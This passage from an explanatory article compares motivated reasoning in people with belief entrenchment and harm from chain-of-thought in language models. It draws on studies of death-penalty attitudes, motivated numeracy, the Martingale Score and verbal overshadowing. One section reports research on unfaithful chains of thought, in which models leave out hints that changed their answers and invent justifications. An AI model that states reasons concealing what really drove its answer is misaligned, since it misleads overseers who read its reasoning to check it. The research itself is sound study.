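| 2014 | Finds deterrence | +2.9 | +2.2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 2014 | Finds no deterrence | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.7 | −1.9 |

When students in the 1979 study had seen only a result, supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. After reading the details, supporters reported becoming more favourable and opponents less favourable, whichever study they had read. They seem to have used the details to explain away the unwelcome result. The 2014 repeat supports this explanation less well, because participants had already discounted the unwelcome study when they knew only its result, and reading the details changed little.

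In both experiments, people also rated the study they agreed with as better conducted and more convincing. This may not always be a mistake. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it, just as you should doubt a bathroom scale that shows you have lost 30 kilos overnight.

The claim that both sides became more extreme is much weaker, because it depends on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock write that no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading has found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment in which they randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. Both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. Among people without extreme views, each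 study shifted belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, in the direction of the study's finding.

Kuhn and Lao had reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996). They found that after reading mixed evidence, people sometimes move from a moderate view to an extreme one, but not often. They distinguished this change from that of people who start out neutral and form a moderate view.

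### Numeracy and politics

If reasoning serves to defend a belief, people who reason better should defend theirs better. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,111 American adults. Participants first solved nine word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to use numbers. Each person then saw a table of results from an invented study, which in one version was about a skin cream.

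| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the patients who used it got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128). Many people see that 223 is larger than both 75 and 107 and conclude that the cream works. Another version swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Two more used the same numbers to count cities where crime fell or rose, among those that had banned carrying concealed handguns and those that hadn't.

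Overall, 59% of people chose the wrong answer. With the skin cream, numeracy helped regardless of politics, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth were right. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that when the data showed that the ban increased crime, a conservative Republican who had solved seven of the nine word problems was 21 percentage points more likely to be right than one who had solved three. When the data showed that the ban reduced crime, the advantage was only three points. For liberal Democrats, the advantages were 32 points when the data showed a decrease in crime and 11 when they showed an increase.

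As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. Among people who had solved seven problems, those whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it didn't. Among people who had solved three, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people, like everyone else, accept the obvious reading of the table if it suits them, but keep working and find the right answer if it doesn't. This kind of reasoning never makes a right answer wrong, but it corrects only the errors that go against a person's own side.

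#### Replications

The difference between those gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so chance could have exaggerated it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a larger test with 2,355 Americans and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Kahan and one of his co-authors had argued that earlier replications failed because their samples weren't representative. Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel, and one of the original researchers confirmed that it met this objection.

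People were 9.3 points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, so there was some bias. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy about equally, by 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and by 11.0 when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only two among the more numerate half. That is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

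Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. The count depends partly on how one defines a successful replication. For instance, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) say in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* that they reproduced the effect with 746 Western Europeans. But they found no greater division among the highly numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failure.

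Numeracy is a lasting trait, so comparing more and less numerate people doesn't show what more deliberation would do to the same person. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) varied deliberation directly by limiting time. They gave about 1,200 Swedes similar tables on immigration and crime and on gender quotas and company profits. Half had 45 seconds per table, and half had as long as they liked. The typical time was 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without, but the limit did not change the amount of bias. More numerate people were less biased about immigration but more biased about quotas.

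Prior beliefs may matter as much as political identity. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found extra bias among numerate people when they grouped their 1,000 participants by prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for the same pattern and not found it.

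Yu and Opfer also showed each row of the table as a line divided into two coloured parts, so that people could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, whether or not the data suited people's politics. Like a lack of statistical knowledge, difficulty comparing proportions seems to cause many of the errors in this task. The divided lines remove that difficulty without people having to become less partisan.

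Together, these experiments show that people often read data in a way that favours their side. They provide little support for the claim that skilled reasoners do this more, and the largest test found that skill mostly makes people more accurate.

### Reasoning as persuasion

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that people's one-sided search for reasons is puzzling only if the function of reasoning is to find the truth. They propose that reasoning evolved for devising and evaluating arguments meant to persuade. A person trying to convince others has little use for reasons against their own view, but a listener needs to examine arguments critically because other people may be wrong or dishonest. If they are right, people will be one-sided when they produce arguments and more demanding when they judge someone else's.

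The theory predicts that people will reason badly alone and better in company. Someone thinking alone produces arguments for one side and hears no objections, so they may become more convinced without learning anything new. In a discussion, other people can criticize those arguments. In one result that Mercier and Sperber cite, reported by the Wilson Quarterly (2011), people working alone got about 10% of the answers right on a difficult logic test, while people working in groups got 80%.

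A member who knows the answer may convince the rest, but that can explain only part of such a gap. If 10% of people can solve a problem alone, a random group of five will include at least one of them about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). For groups to reach 80%, many must have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects to the evolutionary part of Mercier and Sperber's argument. That part depends on the claim that it is an advantage to get others to share your beliefs, which Dogramaci says they haven't adequately argued for. If a hunter wrongly thinks the deer have gone north and persuades the whole camp, everyone goes hungry, including the hunter. Persuasion clearly benefits the persuader when people's interests conflict, as when two hunters dispute who should get the larger share, but many of the beliefs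 people defend don't involve such conflicts.

The advice to discuss a question with people who disagree doesn't depend on how reasoning evolved. The theory also doesn't mean that thinking alone usually does harm. In Bago and De Neys's two-answer experiments, people deliberating alone changed answers from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. But those problems had definite answers, and the participants had nothing at stake. One-sided reasoning probably does more harm when people care about the outcome and nothing forces them to notice a mistake.

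### Predictable changes of belief

Language models have no party loyalty, but their reasoning may still favour whatever they wrote first. It is hard to tell from a single chain of thought whether this has happened, because a model that becomes more confident may have found good reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a pattern across many questions.

Their test uses a rule of probability, which is that the average change you expect in your own belief should be zero. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a parcel will arrive today, and you are about to check the tracking page. If you knew the page would raise your estimate to 90%, you should say 90% already. If it might either raise your estimate to 90% or lower it to 60%, the 10-point rise must be twice as likely as the 20-point fall. Your estimate will then probably go up, but the average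 change is still zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He and colleagues express each belief *b* as a probability between 0 and 1 and fit a straight line to the changes that follow:

Δ*b* = *Mb* + *c*

Here Δ*b* is the change in the belief, and the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner, both *M* and *c* should be zero. With *M* = 0.1 and *c* = −0.05, a belief of 0.8 changes by 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03 on average, to 0.83, and a belief of 0.2 changes by 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 on average, to 0.17. Both beliefs move further from 0.5. If the same rule applied at every step, 0.8 would become about 0.98 after five steps, and 0.2 would become about 0.02.

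The test needs no answer key, so researchers can use it on questions that have no agreed answer. He and colleagues had models forecast events that took place after the models' training and judge contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. The models also read a summary and reviews of a scientific paper and decided whether a conference should accept it.

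The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. Each model worked step by step under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o also acted as a judge, reading each chain of thought and giving a probability after every step.

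The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction. The table shows the average slope per step for the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Questions | No added instruction | Think critically | Argue for your belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

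The three negative slopes all came from paper decisions in which the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. That instruction should produce the most entrenchment, so these results suggest that the slope doesn't always measure entrenchment.

#### Entrenched or just cautious at first?

A positive slope can also mean that the first forecasts were too cautious. Suppose a model's knowledge justifies a probability of 0.9 on some questions and 0.1 on others. Its first forecasts are 0.7 and 0.3, and after some reasoning they become 0.9 and 0.1. The reasoning has improved the forecasts, but the slope is still strongly positive. The changes, +0.2 and −0.2, differ by 0.4, and so do the first forecasts, which gives a slope of 0.4/0.4 = 1.

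The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If the events happen as often as the model's knowledge implies, the cautious statements score 0.13 and the later ones 0.09.

In forecasting, He and colleagues found that the combinations of models and prompts with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a slope of zero, the typical score was slightly below 0.25, and at 0.04 it was above 0.25, which is worse than saying 0.5 every time. This favours entrenchment over caution, because if caution were the explanation, larger slopes should go with better forecasts. But the correlation can't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. An instruction to ignore the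 other side, for instance, may increase the slope and damage the forecast in separate ways.

For the other questions, about paper decisions and opinions, we can't rule out caution as the explanation. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions, perhaps because conferences' decisions are themselves inconsistent, and opinions have no answer key. These two kinds of question also had the largest slopes when the models had no added instruction.

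The slope may also partly reflect how the judge responds to a one-sided text. The judge was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including its belief before the first step. If a model has already settled on an answer and then lists four arguments for it, the judge's confidence could rise with each argument even though the model's view never changed. The judge's beliefs agreed fairly well with those of two people who rated the same chains of thought (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each person rated only about 20 problems.

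Even if reasoning did entrench the models' beliefs, He and colleagues found that it had a small tendency to move them closer to the truth on questions with known outcomes. DeepSeek-R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models, and its beliefs more often changed in the right direction. This may mean that training a model to reason reduces entrenchment, but one model from early 2025 is too little evidence to say so.

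### The critical-thinking prompt

The instruction to think critically began, "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong." It also told the model to question its prior opinion and be very cautious about reinforcing it. According to He and colleagues, the average slope was 0.075 without it and 0.072 with it. The margins of error were 0.014 and 0.018, so this difference could easily be chance. With the instruction to argue only for its existing belief, the average was 0.082. (These averages seem to ignore minus signs, since that is the only way to get their figure of 0.086 for paper decisions from the published slopes.)

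In forecasting, the critical prompt appears to have had a larger effect, reducing the average slope from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of the reduction came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose slope fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Excluding Gemini, the average was 0.022 without the prompt and 0.021 with it. The slope also fell for DeepSeek-R1 and one of the Llama models, and it rose for the other three.

He and colleagues suggest that training has already given models most of what such a prompt could add. If so, the prompt resembles "think step by step", which stopped helping much once models did it by default. Or the prompt may be too vague. Like the instruction to be fair in the 1984 death penalty experiment, it describes an attitude rather than a specific thing to do. He and colleagues didn't test a prompt telling the model to make the case against its current answer, so their results don't show which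 explanation is right.

Each model also debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. If Mercier and Sperber's account of people carried over to models, opposition should reduce entrenchment. The averages calculated from the published slopes are mixed. In forecasting, the average slope fell from 0.037 with a chain of thought to −0.010 with debate, and none of the 18 debate slopes was clearly different from zero. For opinions it fell from 0.102 to 0.072, but for paper decisions it rose from 0.057 to 0.143. The comparison is rough because the measure covers one step at a time, and a turn in a debate may contain more argument than a paragraph of a chain of thought.

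### A search that looked for confirmation

He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without looking anything up. When a model can search the web, an early belief can also influence what it searches for. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a system in which one copy of Qwen3-8B planned the work and passed tasks to others that could search the web, run code or read files. They compared the system's performance with the planner's reasoning on and off.

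In one case, reasoning brought up a strong belief about part of the question, and the planner wrote a query to confirm it, but the search didn't find the answer. With reasoning off, the planner wrote a neutral query and got the right answer in one search. In another case, the reasoning planner treated an online document as inaccessible and stopped without trying to open it. Żywot and colleagues describe both failures as internal rationalization replacing outside checks.

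They chose these cases to illustrate failures, and reasoning helped the system much more often than it hurt. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that often require tools, the system solved 21 tasks with no reasoning and 38 when the planner reasoned. Without reasoning, the planner often returned its first plausible guess without checking it. With reasoning, it could identify when evidence was needed and plan how to get it. The planner also used its tools less when it reasoned, averaging 1.1 calls per question across all the tests instead of 2.7, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better searches.

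### Reasons that hide the cause

A chain of thought can also justify an answer without including what led the model to give it. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the hint appears in the chain of thought.

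Turpin and colleagues used a similar method on GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave the models several solved examples and arranged the options so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, wrote plausible arguments for it, and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Reasoning models from early 2025 mentioned hints more often, but still in a minority of cases. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

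The written arguments may still have played a part. The hint may have led the model to consider C, and the model may then have looked for and found reasons to support it. The reasoning would then have entrenched an answer that came from the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the argument can't tell that a remark about a professor determined the answer.

Models sometimes invent justifications even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was larger or earlier than Y, and separately whether Y was larger or earlier than X. Some models said yes both times and argued for each answer, although the two answers can't both be true. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on only 0.04%. Newer models can therefore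 be very consistent on simple comparisons. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that didn't mention most of the hints, so consistent answers don't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

People do something similar. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

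## Tasks in which putting thoughts into words does harm

The shoppers explained their choice of stockings only after making it, so the explanation couldn't affect the choice. In other experiments, people who put their thoughts into words before deciding did worse than people who didn't. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave language models versions of six tasks in which psychologists had reported this kind of harm, to find out whether the human results could predict where a chain of thought would lower a model's accuracy.

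The models date from 2024 or shortly before. To get direct answers, the researchers cut off each response after ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning; in the other condition, they asked the model to reason first. Each pair in the table gives the result for direct answers and then for a chain of thought. The vehicle score is the number of passes through a list a model needed to get every item right, so lower is better.

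| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 50% | 87.5 → 64.4% | 65.9 → 67.7% | 70.7 → 62.7% | 68.0 → 62.0% |
| Faces | 20% | 64.0 → 51.2% | 97.8 → 94.8% | 44.0 → 29.6% | 66.0 → 54.6% |
| Vehicles (passes) | – | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 | – |
| Logical inconsistency (largest set) | 50% | 53.2 → 93.9% | 65.2 → 67.5% | 62.7 → 58.8% | 73.2 → 68.2% |
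| Tilting cups | 25% | 38 → 40% | 42 → 38% | 42 → 38% | 35 → 36% |
| Apartments (average of three sets) | 25% | 61 → 63% | 64 → 76% | 55 → 64% | – |

The chain of thought did fairly consistent harm in the first three tasks and had mixed effects in the last three.

### Artificial grammars

An artificial grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Any route along the arrows from start to end spells a valid string. People study some valid strings without seeing the diagram, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They usually beat chance without being able to say what the rules are. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people did worse when the researchers had prompted them to put their thoughts into words. However, only some studies have found that looking for explicit rules does harm.

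Liu and colleagues drew 100 diagrams. For each one, a model saw 15 valid strings and judged 44 new ones, half of which had one letter changed. Seven of the eight models tested both with and without a chain of thought did worse with it. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview judged 57.7% of a smaller set of 440 strings correctly, while GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered directly. These are different models, but GPT-4o's own accuracy also fell to 62.5% when it reasoned about a set of 440.

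In one published failure, the examples included DGBDC, FDQMUMR and FDMQUQC, and the new string was DGBDQC. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the new string because it had six. The examples had five to seven letters, and the new string was valid. Every pair of neighbouring letters (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) occurs in those three examples. Perhaps a direct answer can draw on many small overlaps like these at once, whereas the written reasoning relied on a single false rule that was easy to state.

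Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to use pairs of letters, but its accuracy with a chain of thought rose only to 68.4%, which suggests that looking for the wrong kind of rule was not the whole problem. Generating several lines of reasoning and voting for the best one brought accuracy to 64.6%. Reasoning also did harm with most simpler diagrams. With four points instead of six, accuracy was 83.7% for direct answers and 66.5% with reasoning. With three points, both were perfect.

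### Describing a face

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face in writing, while others did an unrelated task. Of those who had described him, 38% picked him out of a line-up of eight photographs, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

The effect was replicated in a large study, but its size depends heavily on timing. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories that had registered their plans in advance. Their instructions mistakenly had people describe the robber immediately after the video and then spend 20 minutes on a crossword before the line-up. Describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points. Twenty-two of the laboratories then used the original order, with the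 crossword first and the description just before the line-up. All 22 found a loss, and the overall loss was 16 points. An earlier analysis that combined many studies had estimated the loss at about 12 points.

Changing the order altered both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so the experiment can't separate the two. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, points out that witnesses rarely see a line-up just after describing someone, so the effect would matter less to the police if it occurs only then. If it requires only a delay between the crime and the description, it could affect many cases.

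It is also unclear whether describing a face damages the memory of it. People who had described the robber were more likely to say wrongly that he wasn't in the line-up, and less likely to pick the wrong man. The description may simply have made them more reluctant to choose anyone. The robber was always in the line-up, so this reluctance could only make them less accurate. In a line-up of innocent people, it would have prevented mistakes. Alogna and colleagues therefore recommend testing both kinds of line-up.

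Schooler accepts that the effect is smaller and narrower than he first reported. He adds that several of his related findings, on insight problems, analogies, and memory for music and maps, also became harder to reproduce after the first experiments.

#### Faces in models

Liu and colleagues gave models a computer-generated image of a face and asked which of five others showed the same person. In each of the 500 problems, all the faces fit the same description, such as an old white man with short, straight grey hair and blue eyes. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, although one model's drop could be due to chance. Two open-weight models scored worse than random guessing even when answering directly. Weaker models often replied that all the images showed the same person.

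This resembles the human result, but the cause is probably different. People had to remember the robber. The models still had the first image in their input when they chose, so describing it can't have hurt their choices by damaging a memory.

Another possibility is that reasoning directs a model towards features that have names, which don't help when all the faces share them. In one failure, GPT-4o chose an image because of its ear shape and hairstyle. If so, reasoning should do less harm when the faces have different descriptions. Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 problems, and reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, a larger loss than before. They also reduced the task to two images, in case reasoning made the model lose track of the images' order. Accuracy still fell from 72% to 62%, which suggests that order wasn't the main problem, though with 100 problems this drop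 could be chance.

### Rules with exceptions

Explaining things helps people find broad patterns, but it can slow their learning when a pattern has exceptions. Williams and colleagues showed this in 2013 by having people learn to sort vehicles into two classes. Those who had to explain the classifications learned more slowly and made more errors.

In Liu and colleagues' version, each list has ten vehicles. One feature, such as "drives in jungles" or "heavily insulated", suggests a warm or a cold climate and predicts the class of eight vehicles, while the other two are exceptions. The number of doors, the seat covers and the transmission are irrelevant. Each vehicle has a unique licence plate. The model guesses a vehicle's class, is told whether it was right, and moves on to the next. It repeats the list in a new order each time until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes.

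A model can follow the climate rule or remember the class that goes with each plate.

| Strategy | Right on first pass | Right on second pass | Right on later passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the climate rule | Up to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Remember each plate | About 5, by guessing | 10 | 10 |

Following the rule works better at first but can never give a perfect pass. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. With a chain of thought, it did better on the first pass than when it answered directly, but after 15 passes it still got only about eight of the ten right. When it answered directly, it usually got all ten right by the second or third pass.

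GPT-4o was probably getting the same vehicles wrong repeatedly, not making random slips. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each vehicle right, it would have an 11% chance of a perfect pass (0.8¹⁰) and would need 7.6 passes on average, counting a failure as 15, but it needed 12.5. Asking again would not remove this kind of bias.

Unlike in the grammar task, specific instructions solved the problem. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate, it reached a perfect pass in 11 of 30 trials. When they told it to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it reached one in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it was perfect on the second pass in all 15 trials, as it was when answering directly. GPT-4o could therefore do the task while reasoning, but by default it reasoned about the wrong features.

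A further experiment suggests that the model wasn't just choosing a general rule over memorisation. Liu and colleagues replaced the plate with a code of 0 or 1 that matched the class exactly, giving the model a rule as simple as the climate rule but without exceptions. GPT-4o with a chain of thought still failed to reach a perfect pass within the new limit of seven passes in 29 of 30 trials, while direct answers needed an average of 1.8 passes. The reasoning may have favoured the climate because it sounds like a more plausible reason than an arbitrary code for putting a vehicle in a class.

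### Three tasks with mixed results

#### Logical inconsistency

Suppose someone says, "If it is raining, the ground is always wet," and then, "It is raining, but the ground is not wet." The two statements can't both be true. In a 2012 experiment by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, people who first explained how such a pair could both be true were worse at recognising the inconsistency than people who judged first and explained afterwards.

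Liu and colleagues built 3,216 problems of this form, half of them consistent. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 points on the two larger sets, and Llama 3.1 70B also improved a lot. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost a few points on those sets. The researchers suggest that most models did better because their training data contained a lot of formal logic, while the people in the original study were chosen because they lacked expertise in it.

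The people and the models also got different instructions. The people had to defend a contradiction. Under one of the two prompts, the models only had to reason before answering, and under the other they had to say why the second statement could be true. That statement usually could be true on its own, so a model could answer without explaining away the conflict.

#### Tilting cups

In the second task, a person sees a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape, and estimates how full the empty one would have to be for the water in both to reach the rim at the same tilt. Schwartz and Black found in 1999 that people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Liu and colleagues turned the task into 100 multiple-choice questions and found no significant difference in performance with and without reasoning in words for any of five models. They suggest that the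 models had no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words didn't replace a better method.

Words and symbols aren't necessarily a bad way to solve the problem, though. For a rectangular glass of width *w* and height *H*, filled to a height *h* of at least *H*/2, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ where

tan θ = 2(*H* − *h*)/*w*

If the first glass is 2 wide and 4 high and contains water to a height of 3, tan θ is 1. For the same θ, a glass 4 wide and 5 high also needs water to a height of 3. A chain of thought is well suited to this calculation if the model can measure the glasses in the picture. The models got 31% to 42% right in either condition, so inaccurate measurement may have limited their scores. With 100 questions, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain or loss.

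#### Choosing an apartment

In 2004, Ap Dijksterhuis showed people 48 statements about four apartments, displaying each statement for a few seconds. People who then did a distracting task chose the best apartment more often than people who deliberated. This result supported the popular advice to stop thinking consciously about a complicated choice and let the unconscious work on it.

Later evidence goes against that advice. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 399 people, under conditions that should have favoured distraction, and found no advantage for it. They also analysed the earlier experiments together and found that reports of an advantage came from studies with relatively small samples.

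Liu and colleagues gave models 80 statements about each of four apartments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from a chain of thought, depending on how close the apartments were in quality. Claude 3 Opus gained 1 to 15 points, and GPT-4o changed little except on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning. The researchers think models differ from people here because deliberation overloads human memory, while a model can refer back to every statement.

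If distraction doesn't really help people, there is no effect in people for memory to explain. The prompt also included ratings of how much the tenant liked or disliked each feature, so the models could choose by adding up the ratings. A chain of thought usually helps with tasks like addition.

Liu and colleagues accept that their adaptations may have removed the harm in these three tasks. They suggest, for example, that a model with a limited memory might have trouble with the apartment task, as people were expected to. The adaptations may also have affected the results in the tasks where models did show harm. The face task no longer tested memory, and in the vehicle task the models reasoned before each guess, while people had explained each answer after learning it. Similar results in people and models may therefore have different causes.

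### Do human failures predict model failures?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their six tasks revealed harm better than other tasks did. They had 50 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought, counting each model and set of questions separately. For reference, they used 378 comparisons from the tests by Sprague and colleagues.

They used bootstrapping, randomly drawing 50 of the 378 reference comparisons, with repeats allowed, 100,000 times. No sample had as large an average loss of accuracy as the psychology tasks, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which a chain of thought lowered accuracy. Choosing tasks by their effect on people therefore finds more failures than choosing at random from the reference tasks.

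However, the method treats the 50 comparisons as independent evidence, although they come from only six tasks and many involve the same models. Fifteen come from the logic task. Six tasks are a small sample for judging whether the approach would work on a new one.

A large part of the result may also come from the reference tasks, which included mathematics and logic, where a chain of thought usually helps models. The published tables give accuracy for 47 of the psychology comparisons, all except the three for vehicles, and accuracy fell by an average of only 0.3 points across them. So a chain of thought did not bring the usual gain in these tasks, but the figures don't show that it generally did harm.

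Accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons on the grammar, face and vehicle tasks, and in 13 of 32 on the other three tasks. This split fits well with Liu and colleagues' reasoning about which human limits models share. A stronger test would be to publish such predictions for new tasks before running them.

### Newer models

The experiment is hard to repeat on current models because it requires answers without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, note that developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. They also found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had stopped models from reasoning in their "direct" answers. With a chain of thought, the most accurate of their 36 models scored 2.7 points higher than when it was merely asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points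 higher than when it was forced to give one. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with their ten-token limit.

In 2025, models prompted to reason still had trouble learning patterns from examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) covers nine sets of such tasks, including grids of symbols where the model has to infer a transformation. Models scored 5.1 points higher on average when they answered directly than when they wrote out a chain of thought, and the gap widened as they saw more examples. Larger models such as GPT-4o sometimes did equally well both ways. The main experiment left out reasoning models because they couldn't answer directly.

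Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models. They invented rules for chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked the models to work out the rules from records of play. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. The special rules were harder, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

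Jin and colleagues represent reasoning as a series of steps that each move the model's belief towards or away from the right answer. Ignoring noise, a step multiplies the remaining error by

1 − γα

Here γ is how far the step changes the belief, and α is how well the question asked at that step fits the problem. With γ = 0.5, a question that fits perfectly (α = 1) halves the error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. GPT-4o's attention to climate in the vehicle task would be an example of a misleading question. This describes how reasoning could do harm but doesn't prove that it did in the games.

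The models also differed in more than reasoning. Jin and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. GPT-4o judged whether each proposed rule was correct, including those it had proposed itself. Switching reasoning on and off in one model would be a fairer test.

Tests that compare the same model with and without reasoning have found less harm. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) made this comparison for Qwen3 models on questions meant to reveal excessive reasoning, and found little evidence that reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for most types of answer. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on strings of letters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it was given one example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. But these tasks include checking for palindromes,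 whose rule is easy to state, so they don't test the unstated patterns of an artificial grammar.

#### Associations learned from text

If reasoning interferes with patterns a model has absorbed without stating them, it might also weaken stereotypes, which partly reflect how often words occur together. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* by having models pair words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias.

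Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

Apsel and Jones then used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for instance, often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". If reasoning generally disrupts learned patterns, it should have weakened these associations too, but they found no reduction. Perhaps reasoning helped some models identify a sensitive topic and apply their training on it. The result counts against a broad parallel between people and models, though it doesn't test whether reasoning still disrupts the learning of a new grammar.

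### Reasoning about images

A description of an image leaves most of it out, and faces are an extreme case. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions a way to observe this loss. A model describes an image, generates a new image from the description, describes that one, and so on. With some models the image drifts from the original within a few rounds, while others preserve it better.

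In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The table shows the average gain from low to high reasoning effort across 18 models from 2026. As before, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers four versions of it correctly four times each.

| Type of question | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 points |
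| Keeping to constraints | 28.5 points |
| Editing or reversing sequences | 26.0 points |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 points |
| Reading charts | 5.0 points |
| Identifying colours | 4.9 points |
| Following arrows and pointers | 2.0 points |
| Counting objects | 1.9 points |

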